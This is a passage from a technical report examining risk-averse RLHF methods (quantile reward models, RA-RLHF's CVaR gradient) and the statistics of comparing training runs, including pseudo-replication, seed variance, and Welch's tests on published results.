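The final distribution does keep the spread within an attribute. Suppose a safety attribute has a weight of 0.3 and a 10% chance of being 0 instead of 1, while all other attributes are fixed. The final quantiles at 0.05 and 0.1 are then 0.3 lower than the rest. The final distribution can also have two peaks, as Dorka wants, provided the attributes themselves do.

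In one respect, averaging the attributes' quantiles exaggerates the spread, because it assumes that all attributes reach their low values together. With two equally weighted attributes, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the averaged 0.05 quantile is 0.05. If the attributes varied independently, the 0.05 quantile of their average would be about 0.16.

The appropriate rule depends on how people judge responses. If everyone weighs the attributes as the gating network does, a response that scores 0 on one attribute and 1 on the other is worth 0.5 to each of them. If half of the raters care only about one attribute and half only about the other, the mixture is correct. Dorka motivates the method with responses that some users find excellent and others poor, and the mixture fits this case better when those users care about different attributes. A penalty on the variance between criteria,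 like the one Montero and colleagues use, would retain the disagreement that averaging removes.

### Two policies trained with one reward model

Both policies began from a Llama-3 8B model that Dorka had fine-tuned for one epoch on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. He trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the network's weights) and merged them into the model before reinforcement learning. This fine-tuned model was also the reference policy for the KL penalty.

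For reinforcement learning, he used RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with two responses per prompt. Each response's advantage is its own reward minus the other's, so the update makes the higher-reward response more likely and the other less likely. The batch size was 1,024, the learning rate was fixed at 0.0001, prompts had fewer than 348 tokens, and responses had at most 512.

The two policies differed in how they turned the 19 final quantiles q₁, …, q₁₉ into a reward:

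- Risk-neutral: (1/19) · Σ qᵢ
- Risk-averse: (1/19) · Σ [−exp(−λqᵢ)]

By the end of training, the risk-averse policy had higher estimates than the risk-neutral policy at the quantiles Dorka plots, from 0.05 to 0.25, and a similar mean reward. He concludes that the risk-averse policy produces fewer very poor responses without a loss in overall performance.

The figure's caption describes two policies, one for each objective, and the text mentions no repeated runs. Dorka published the reward model, *QRM-Llama3-8B*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account name nicolinho. The page includes the weights, configuration and model code, but no trained policies, policy-training scripts or logs that could be used to estimate the variation between runs.

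Besides treating disagreement differently, the exponential utility changes the scale of the reward, and therefore the relative strength of the KL penalty. When every quantile is near 0.7 and λ = 1, raising them all by 0.01 raises the utility by only 0.005, so the same β makes the KL penalty about twice as strong relative to the reward as in risk-neutral training. At λ = 5, the penalty is between six and seven times as strong. Dorka doesn't report λ or β, or say whether he rescaled the utility to compensate.

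The utility also makes training averse to variation in outcomes, even when raters agree about every response. If the reward model predicts no disagreement, all 19 quantiles of a response are equal. At λ = 5, improving a response from 0.2 to 0.3 still raises the utility about 20 times as much as improving one from 0.8 to 0.9, so risk-averse training would concentrate on bad responses and hard prompts. Using each response's certainty equivalent as its reward would avoid both complications. Raising all the quantiles by 0.01 would raise the reward by 0.01, and responses without disagreement would earn the same reward under both objectives.

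The two policies have similar mean rewards but may differ in how far they moved from the reference policy. At the exact optimum, the risk-neutral policy maximises mean reward minus a KL penalty, so any other policy with the same mean reward must be at least as far from the reference policy. Plotting reward against KL would show whether this holds for the risk-averse policy, but Dorka reports no KL values.

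### Average quantiles and the worst responses

Each response has a predicted reward distribution with its own 0.05 quantile. A curve of the 0.05 quantile over training has to summarise these values for many responses, presumably by averaging them. This average differs from the 0.05 quantile of the responses' scores, which is the score that the worst 5% of responses fall below.

For example, suppose 90% of policy A's responses have a 0.05 quantile of 0.6 and the other 10% have a 0.05 quantile of 0.1, while all of policy B's responses have a 0.05 quantile of 0.5. Policy A has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.5, even though a tenth of its responses are very bad and none of policy B's are. If each response's mean score is 0.1 above its 0.05 quantile, the 0.05 quantile of the mean scores across each policy's responses is 0.2 for policy A and 0.6 for policy B.

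Averaging over responses removes the differences between them from the tail, just as averaging over attributes removes the differences between attributes. A rise in the plotted curves means that a typical response has a better predicted lower tail. The policy could achieve this by producing fewer terrible responses or by making ordinary ones slightly less divisive. Testing Dorka's claim about fewer very poor responses requires counting them directly, for example by measuring the share of responses whose mean or 0.05 quantile is below a threshold chosen in advance.

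Later work has targeted the distribution of outputs directly. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that lets developers specify an improvement at any quantile of that distribution.

### Evaluation with the training reward model

The reward model that supplied the training reward also produced the curves. They show that the policy achieved the higher predicted lower quantiles it was rewarded for, but not that people would find its worst responses less bad.

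Even a reward model with purely random errors would tend to produce this result. Suppose the true 0.05 quantile of every response is 0.4, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimate out of 16 will have an average estimated quantile of about 0.58, while a policy that ignores the estimates will average 0.4. The true quantile is 0.4 for both, so the whole apparent gain comes from selecting responses whose quantiles the model overestimates. Reinforcement learning selects more gradually, but it also favours responses whose errors raise their reward.

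The bias favours the risk-neutral policy on mean reward, because that policy was trained on the estimated mean and so benefits most from errors in that estimate. If the risk-averse policy still achieved a similar mean, the finding that risk aversion reduced average reward only slightly is somewhat more credible than the finding that it improved the tail.

An independent evaluation would score responses from both policies with a gold reward, or ask people to rate them. It would also need to assess the tail. One score per response is enough to estimate how often a policy produces bad responses, but estimating how much people disagree about a single response requires several raters or another distributional model.

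### Thousands of responses from one run

Suppose a researcher fertilises one field, leaves another unfertilised, and measures 5,000 plants in each. The average heights will be very precise, but the fields may also differ in soil and drainage. Treating the plants as 5,000 independent tests of the fertiliser is called pseudo-replication. The researcher applied the fertiliser to a whole field, so how much they can learn about its effect depends on the number of fields.

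A training objective likewise applies to a whole training run. All responses from one policy share that run's random seed, its prompt order and whatever the policy happened to discover early in training.

In a hypothetical comparison, two policies each write 5,000 responses, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√5,000 = 0.0028 for each average score and 0.004 for the difference between them. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.62, the gap is five standard errors and p is below one in a million, so the researcher can be confident that these two policies have different average scores.

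If the average score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across training seeds, the standard error of the difference between the objectives, with one run each, is √(2 × 0.03² + 0.004²) = 0.043. The gap of 0.02 is less than half of that. Two runs with the same objective would differ by at least 0.02 about 64% of the time.

A test that accounts only for variation among responses would find a significant difference between two runs of the same objective about 85% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This false positive rate would rise with the number of responses, to about 95% at 50,000 per policy. For estimating the effect of the objective, 5,000 responses from one run are about as informative as 45 responses that each come from a separately trained policy.

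Here is how the averages might look if the researcher trained five policies for each objective:

| Pair of runs | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

The gap in every row would be highly significant in a test over that row's 10,000 responses. A researcher who had trained only the third pair would have reported a gap of 15 standard errors in favour of risk-neutral training. Pooling the 25,000 responses for each objective doesn't solve the problem, since it makes the overall gap of 0.01 look like more than five standard errors. The correct calculation takes one average per run and computes the standard error from the spread of those averages. This gives a standard error of 0.021 for the difference,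 about twice the gap.

Other forms of pseudo-replication are easy to miss in training curves. If one curve stays above the other for hundreds of steps, those steps are not independent evidence, because each step updates the policy from the previous one. Likewise, a higher estimate at all five quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 is much closer to one observation than to five. The estimates come from the same responses, and a response with a high 0.05 quantile usually has a high 0.1 quantile too.

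A standard error can support different claims depending on what the researcher repeated:

| Source of variation included | Claim that the standard error can support |
|---|---|
| Responses to a fixed set of prompts | These two policies differ on these prompts |
| Prompts and responses | These two policies differ on prompts of this kind |
| Training runs, prompts and responses | The objectives produce different policies with this reward model |
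| Reward models, training runs, prompts and responses | The objectives produce different policies when the reward model is also retrained |

One run per objective can support the claims in the top two rows, given enough responses and prompts. Dorka's conclusion that the risk-averse utility produces a policy with fewer very poor responses belongs in the third row. A standard error for that conclusion would require an estimate of the variation between runs, which his experiment does not provide.

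## When identical training gives different results

Estimating the variation between training runs requires repeating the training, which is expensive for language models. Researchers therefore studied this variation first in simulated robots and video games, where they could do many more runs.

### One algorithm that looks like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, the algorithm from which PPO developed, to train a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09, a gap of about nine standard errors, and p = 0.0016.

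There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The example therefore shows that a false difference can arise, but it does not show how often this happens. The averaged test is also hard to interpret, because successive points on a learning curve are not independent.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a significant difference between runs of the same algorithm. Their opening example compares two groups of five runs of the same code on the same robot, and the difference is significant (p = 0.031). They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variances, gave a false positive slightly more than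 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test gave one about 10% of the time.

The bootstrap test repeatedly resamples the runs in each group with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences in means as a confidence interval. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a handful of runs represents that distribution poorly. With only two runs per group, the interval excludes zero whenever both runs of one algorithm beat both runs of the other, which happens a third of the time even when the algorithms are identical.

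### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer extended this work in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They simulated normally distributed scores and recorded how often each test detected a real gap. The table gives the power of Welch's t-test, with the gap measured in between-run standard deviations.

| Runs per algorithm | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
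|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |

With three runs each, the test misses a gap of one standard deviation almost nine times in ten. The bootstrap test detects the same gap 41% of the time, but only because it also reports so many differences that don't exist. For a gap of half a standard deviation, power is 69% with 50 runs each and 94% with 100. By the standard calculation, 80% power requires about 64 runs each.

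Colas and colleagues also ran two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimate that detecting this gap with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs per algorithm, but the standard calculation gives about 20.

A small pilot study is an unreliable basis for deciding how many runs to plan. In an example from a 2018 paper, the correct number is 17 runs per algorithm, but a researcher whose five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would plan only seven. An estimate that low is only about one standard deviation below the average estimate from a five-run pilot.

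### Rankings that changed on re-analysis

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) checked published rankings on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that allows two to three hours of training play per game. Earlier papers had mostly used three to five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical study would have found.

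The usual summary was the median score across games, which was very noisy. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100. Two experiments that each ran the same algorithm 100 times could still differ by 20%.

The clearest reversal involves the algorithms CURL and DER. The published CURL results used the highest of ten evaluations during training, while the usual practice is to report performance at the end. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than the published CURL results, and the re-analysis strongly supports DER as the better algorithm. DER may also be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score.

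Other rankings became uncertain but did not reverse. On a longer version of the Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, as did those for C51 and DQN, although researchers had treated the first algorithm in each pair as an improvement on the second. On a set of robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat.

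When intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the interval for the difference. For SPR and DER, that difference was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more runs.

### Interquartile means, profiles and the missing tail

To replace the median, Agarwal and colleagues recommend several summaries. In their benchmarks, a score of 0 normally means random play and 1 means human performance. Suppose two training methods have eight runs each on one task:

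- Method A: 0.12, 0.22, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.80, 0.90
- Method B: 0.50, 0.52, 0.57, 0.59, 0.61, 0.63, 0.65, 0.73

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For A, this leaves 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, which average 0.63. For B, it leaves 0.57, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63, which average 0.60.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.60 |
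| Interquartile mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CVaR over runs at α = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Share of runs above 0.4 | 75% | 100% |
| Share of runs above 0.75 | 25% | 0% |
| Average shortfall below 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |

The interquartile mean is a good measure of typical performance because, unlike the ordinary mean, it can't be dominated by a very high score on one game (two of the Atari algorithms scored above 50 on a single game). It also has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, because it uses the values of half the scores.

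The same trimming is a defect in a risk-averse comparison, because the interquartile mean ignores any improvement confined to the worst quarter of runs, where a risk-averse method should have its largest effect. If A's two failed runs both rose to 0.59, its CVaR would increase from 0.17 to 0.59, but its interquartile mean would stay at 0.63.

The problem is worse when the tail lies in a policy's responses rather than in the training runs. Each score in the Atari study is an average over 100 episodes, so a rare disastrous episode barely changes the score. Applying the interquartile mean to responses would discard every response that counts towards CVaR at α = 0.25 or below. A better way to compare tails is to compute CVaR over each run's responses and then average across runs.

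A performance profile shows the tail of the score distribution by plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold, like the two shares in the table. A's profile is lower than B's at 0.4 and higher at 0.75, so neither method dominates. Agarwal and colleagues note that a profile of individual episodes, even for a single task, could help to measure an algorithm's reliability. The same plot for individual responses would show how often a policy produces bad ones.

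The optimality gap also includes the lower tail. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, which is normally 1 but is 0.5 in the last row of the table. The general formula for CVaR has the same shortfall term, but with the threshold η instead of a fixed target.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on the same task, averaged over tasks. A wins 38 of the 64 pairs of runs, or 59%. This measure ignores the size of each win, so A's two failures count no more than two narrow losses. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a probability of only 40% to 50% that the algorithm UCB-DrAC improves on another called PLR, although UCB-DrAC's developers had presented it as better.

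They calculate confidence intervals for all these summaries with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs with replacement within each game and recalculates the summary over all games. Pooling 26 games makes up for having few runs of each. The intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For single games, many intervals were still too narrow with 30 runs.

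This method doesn't carry over directly to language models. In the Atari study, each game had its own trained policies, so ten runs on 26 games gave 260 independent training runs. A language model is usually trained once and then tested on every benchmark. If that run went badly, all of its scores may be low, and resampling each benchmark separately would wrongly treat them as independent. The resampling should draw whole training runs instead, which leaves a study with three runs only three values to draw from.

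Reusing a seed doesn't remove the noise either. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully deterministic.

### Evaluation noise in language models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured a different source of variation, the seed used to sample answers. They ran nine existing models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only that seed. On AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, a single model's accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. They call this a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so 15 is more likely a range. Changing the hardware also moved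 one model's score by up to 8 points.

Nobody retrained the models, so none of this variation comes from differences between training runs. To reduce it, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME'24, the gains all fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced by chance. But that range describes single evaluation runs, and an average of many runs is much more precise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, a difference of about 4 points between two 20-run averages is significant on those problems. They report few significant gains from reinforcement learning on models that had already learned from a stronger model's answers, and larger gains on base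 models. These findings concern particular released models from early 2025 and don't show what the same methods would produce if repeated.

### Training noise in language models

To isolate training noise, researchers have to make evaluation noise small or subtract it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed the randomness in answers by always choosing the model's most probable next word. A very large test set also reduces evaluation noise. Subtraction is done on variances, so if run scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and evaluation alone would produce 1.5, training contributes a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 points.

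*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward functions, with three training runs each, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The test set had 51,713 questions, so evaluation noise can explain only a small part of the differences between runs. The figures are the share of questions answered exactly right by the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps.

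| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap plus format | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The standard deviations between runs are 1.5, 1.9 and 2.7 points. The means of the top two rewards differ by only 0.2 points, and their order reverses when the second and third runs of each reward train for longer.

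Other experiments found less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and reported standard deviations over three runs of at most about 0.5 points with 32 billion parameters and between 0.7 and 1.0 with 7 billion. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was 0.19 points from one starting point and 1.08 from another, so one method's variation may not be a good estimate of another's.

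*SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent five times. The agent's accuracy averaged 0.428, compared with 0.404 for an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and both had a standard deviation of 0.008. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so five runs were enough to establish the difference.

These differences in noise greatly affect how many runs an experiment needs. Three runs per method will usually reveal a 2-point gap between methods if the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, but it takes about 17 runs per method if the standard deviation is 2 points.

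The direction of an effect can be more stable than its size. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO under eight seeds across two models, and the new method did better on all six benchmarks every time (p = 0.008 for eight wins out of eight). But for one model, the gain on AIME'24 ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points across seeds.

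All these language-model experiments used rewards based on checkable answers. There is less evidence on how much RLHF results vary between runs. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on PickScore, a reward model of human preferences, with three seeds per method. The final PickScores were 23.56 and 23.22, with standard deviations below 0.02. However, these scores measure the training reward, and runs that match on it may still differ on a gold reward or in the tail.

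The GPT-2 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is closer to the subject of this report. The average gold rewards of its 80 ordinary PPO policies had a standard deviation of 0.28, nearly as large as their mean. RLHF runs can therefore vary widely, though larger models may not show the same variation.

### Selected runs

Choosing which runs to report can make equally good methods look different. If a paper reports the best of five runs for a new method but only one run for an equally good baseline, the new method wins five times in six. Averaging only the best five of ten runs raises the result by about 0.74 standard deviations. Henderson and colleagues name published papers that averaged only their top runs, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that selecting seeds is a multiple-comparisons problem, because each extra seed gives another chance of a favourable result.

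Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect, as CURL's results showed. Some researchers defend reporting the best of N runs because a user could also train N times and keep the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this is a different algorithm, and each run of it consists of N ordinary runs, so testing it properly requires repeating the whole set of N runs.

A main result can be unusually favourable without deliberate selection. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. It reports the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. The main experiment uses seed 42.

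| Seed | Cue-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts | GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

With one attempt, Cue-GRPO leads by 1.0 point in the main experiment but trails under both other seeds, and its average lead across the three is 0.1 points. Comparing every Cue-GRPO run with every GRPO run gives a probability of improvement of 4/9. With 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO leads under all three seeds and the probability is 7/9. Even 7/9 is weak evidence, because two identical methods with three runs each would produce a split at least this uneven 40% of the time.

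In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), the original run was also the most accurate of three, at 69.2% compared with 67.7% and 67.2%. The original run would be the best of three a third of the time by chance, so neither example is a sign of selective reporting. Both papers also published the less favourable runs.

### Unequal tuning

Hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's score on a hopping robot fell from 2,790 to 61 when they replaced a small policy network with a larger one. They also trained TRPO and PPO on HalfCheetah with two activation functions, tanh and ReLU, which determine how each unit in the policy network responds to its input. The table gives average returns over five runs, plus or minus one standard error.

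| Algorithm | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1,939 ± 140 | 3,041 ± 161 |
| PPO | 2,201 ± 323 | 2,971 ± 364 |

When both algorithms use the same activation function, the gap between them is within the noise. If a researcher tuned only TRPO and left PPO at the default (tanh), TRPO would score 840 points higher, a gap of 2.3 standard errors. If they tuned only PPO, it would score 1,032 points higher, a gap of 2.6 standard errors. The code also affects the score, since three implementations of TRPO with the same default settings scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on this robot.

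Tuning also selects for lucky runs. If a researcher tries ten settings with one run each and reports the best score, that score will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high when the settings make no difference. Risk-averse training is especially prone to this bias because it has at least one setting that risk-neutral training lacks, such as λ or the tail fraction. A fair comparison would try as many settings for the risk-neutral method, for example by varying the strength of the KL penalty, and then retrain the chosen configuration of each method with new seeds.

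## Three training runs per policy: Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues trained each of their main policies with three seeds, which gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. They compared ordinary RLHF with Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), a version that gradually restricts training to the responses with the lowest returns.

The policy is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and its task is to continue a text. On IMDB, it receives the start of a film review and should continue it positively. On Jigsaw (comments from Wikipedia talk pages) and RealToxicityPrompts (web text), it should continue the text without toxic language. The reward is the score of an existing sentiment or toxicity classifier.

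### From the whole batch to the worst responses

In each iteration, the policy responds to B prompts and only the B₀ responses with the lowest returns enter the update. For the first i₀ of M iterations, B₀ equals B. It then falls steadily, and at iteration i it is

B₀ = B · [1 − (1 − α) · (i − i₀) / (ρM − i₀)]

until iteration ρM, after which it stays at αB. On IMDB, B is 128, M is 194, i₀ is 30, ρ is 0.95 and α is 0.4. Training therefore uses all 128 responses at first, 90 at iteration 108 and 52 from iteration 185 onwards.

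The nominal tail fraction, α, applies only to the last ten iterations. Over all of training, the updates use about 73% of the responses on IMDB and 62% on Jigsaw, where α is 0.2, so most of the training is only mildly risk-averse. Each run also produces a policy for one final tail fraction, whereas the 2026 method of Liu and colleagues trains one policy for many tail fractions.

### The CVaR policy gradient

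RA-RLHF is based on a formula from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. If R is the return and q is its α-quantile, the gradient of CVaR is

E[(R − q) · ∇log π(y|x) | R ≤ q]

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the network's weights that makes response y more likely. The same result follows from the general formula for CVaR. With η fixed at the quantile, the policy affects only the average of −(η − R)₊/α, which an ordinary policy gradient can maximise as if it were a reward. Small changes in η can be ignored because the formula is already at its maximum in η.

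To estimate the gradient, an algorithm sorts N returns, takes the αN-th lowest as the quantile q, and averages (R − q) · ∇log π over the responses with returns at or below q. None of these responses gets a positive weight, so the update makes each one less likely in proportion to how far its return falls below q.

In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every return changes only the noise in the estimate. In the CVaR gradient, the constant has to be the α-quantile of the returns, and Tamar and colleagues warn that omitting it makes the estimate wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a policy gives a bad response, with return 1, with probability 0.1 and a response with return 2 otherwise. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 1.5, and it falls by 0.05 for each percentage point added to the probability of the bad response, so the gradient with respect to that probability is −5. The formula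 gives this value when the quantile is subtracted. Without the subtraction it gives +3.9, so training would make the bad response more common.

### How RA-RLHF departs from it

RA-RLHF passes the selected responses to PPO without subtracting the quantile. PPO has a second network, the critic, which predicts the return, and it makes responses more likely when their return exceeds the prediction. In RA-RLHF, the critic learns only from the selected responses, and the code then rescales the advantages, normally to an average of zero.

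The table shows the weights for ten responses at α = 0.4, assuming the critic predicts the average of the returns it receives. It omits constant factors.

| Return | Ordinary policy gradient | CVaR gradient | Selected responses with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.6 | −3 | −1.5 |
| −2 | −2.6 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1.6 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | +0.4 to +2.4 | 0 | 0 |

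In the last column, the responses with returns of −1 and 0 become more likely, even though both returns are below the batch average. The six best responses have no effect. In the earlier two-response example, subtracting the average of the tail gives a gradient of −2.8, which has the right sign but is too small.

A real critic's prediction depends on the prompt. If most of the lowest returns come from hard prompts, RA-RLHF is close to ordinary RLHF with more of its updates on hard prompts. This may be a sensible way to train, but it is not quite CVaR optimisation, so results for RA-RLHF may not hold for CVaR optimisation.

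### Why discarding good responses hurts

At α = 0.2, each update depends on only 26 of the 128 responses in a batch. If those 26 vary as much as the rest, the estimated gradient is about 2.2 times as noisy as one averaged over the whole batch. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes this as reducing sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α.

"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" identifies a problem it calls blindness to success. In its maze, a short path to the target passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts an average of 32 from the agent's return, twice the reward for reaching the target. A longer path avoids the guard. The algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, which early in training are those in which the agent met the guard or never reached the target. When the agent happens to take the long path,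 the episode goes well, so the algorithm discards it.

Training can even stop. In the same maze, up to 90% of episodes ended with the same low return because the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. Every return in the tail then equals the quantile, so R − q is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Classifier scores are continuous, so exact ties should be rare for language models. But selection tends to remove good responses to hard prompts, and the policy needs to learn from these. RA-RLHF reduces the problem by starting from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and by using whole batches at first, an idea from Greenberg and colleagues. It does not adopt their method of sampling difficult conditions more often, which puts more useful episodes in each batch.

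A related difficulty is that a policy produces fewer bad responses as it improves, so training has fewer to correct. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to write low-reward responses, then reduce the policy's probability of producing them.

### Learning quantiles from every trajectory

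Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, mix an adjustable policy with a risk-neutral one that learns from all trajectories. This works best when caution matters in only a few states. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, propose a remedy that doesn't need a separate risk-neutral policy. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, and they maximise

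(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(R) + ω · E[q_b(R)]

where b is drawn uniformly between 0 and α. The two terms are equal, so the weight ω doesn't affect which policy is best. It matters because their gradients can be estimated from different data.

For the second term, a network trained by quantile regression predicts the quantiles of the remaining return from each state. An action gets credit if its reward plus the predicted return from the next state exceeds the predicted quantile. This can happen in both good and bad trajectories, so every trajectory contributes. The algorithm also adjusts the quantile level along the trajectory. If the target for the whole trajectory is 5 and the agent earns 2, the remaining target is 3, and the new level is the one at which the next state's predicted return reaches 3.

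Luo and Delage tested the method on three small simulated tasks with ten seeds. In a maze with α = 0.1, each update used 20 trajectories, so the ordinary CVaR gradient depended on only the two worst. The better of those two sets the quantile and gets zero weight, so a single trajectory determined each update. The ordinary method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new one quickly learned to take the safe path. In a lunar-landing task, only the new method almost always landed on the side without random rewards. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates converge to the best policy, and they did not test language models.

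### Tail scores over three seeds

The table gives the average scores for the hardest test prompts, with the standard deviation over three seeds in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −2.465 | −1.161 (0.366) | −0.44 (0.514) |
| Jigsaw | 0.532 | 1.693 (0.027) | 2.057 (0.058) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.152 | 2.561 (0.077) | 2.834 (0.053) |

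Ordinary RLHF produces most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model. RA-RLHF adds a further gain between a fifth and just over half as large as the gain from ordinary RLHF.

The standard deviations measure variation from the reinforcement-learning stage only. Changing the seed had no effect on fine-tuning because of a fault in the code, and Chaudhary and colleagues used a single seed for testing.

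### Welch's test, step by step

Chaudhary and colleagues report no significance tests, so the values below are calculated from their rounded means and standard deviations. Welch's test divides the difference in means by its standard error:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a method's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. For IMDB:

1. The difference is −0.44 − (−1.161) = 0.721.
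2. The squared standard errors are 0.366²/3 = 0.0447 and 0.514²/3 = 0.0881. They add up to 0.1327, so the standard error of the difference is √0.1327 = 0.364.
3. t = 0.721 / 0.364 = 1.98.

The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low for so few runs. The right one depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's test estimates as

(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

For IMDB, Welch's t-test has 0.1327² / (0.0447²/2 + 0.0881²/2) = 3.6 degrees of freedom. The threshold for t at the 5% level is then about 2.9, and t = 1.98 gives p = 0.13.

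The published standard deviations might have been calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 3, as some software does by default, instead of the usual 2. In that case the correct standard deviations are 22% larger and every t is 18% smaller. The last column gives p under this assumption.

| Task | Difference | 95% interval | t | Degrees of freedom | p | p, other definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
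| IMDB | 0.72 | −0.34 to 1.78 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Jigsaw | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.49 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

IMDB has the largest difference in raw score, but its runs vary so much that the difference isn't significant. This is only weak evidence that there is no effect, because the difference is about 1.6 between-run standard deviations. Simulations by Colas and colleagues suggest that a test with three runs per method would usually miss a difference of that size. The other two results are significant under either definition, before correcting for testing three tasks.

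### Exact tests with three runs

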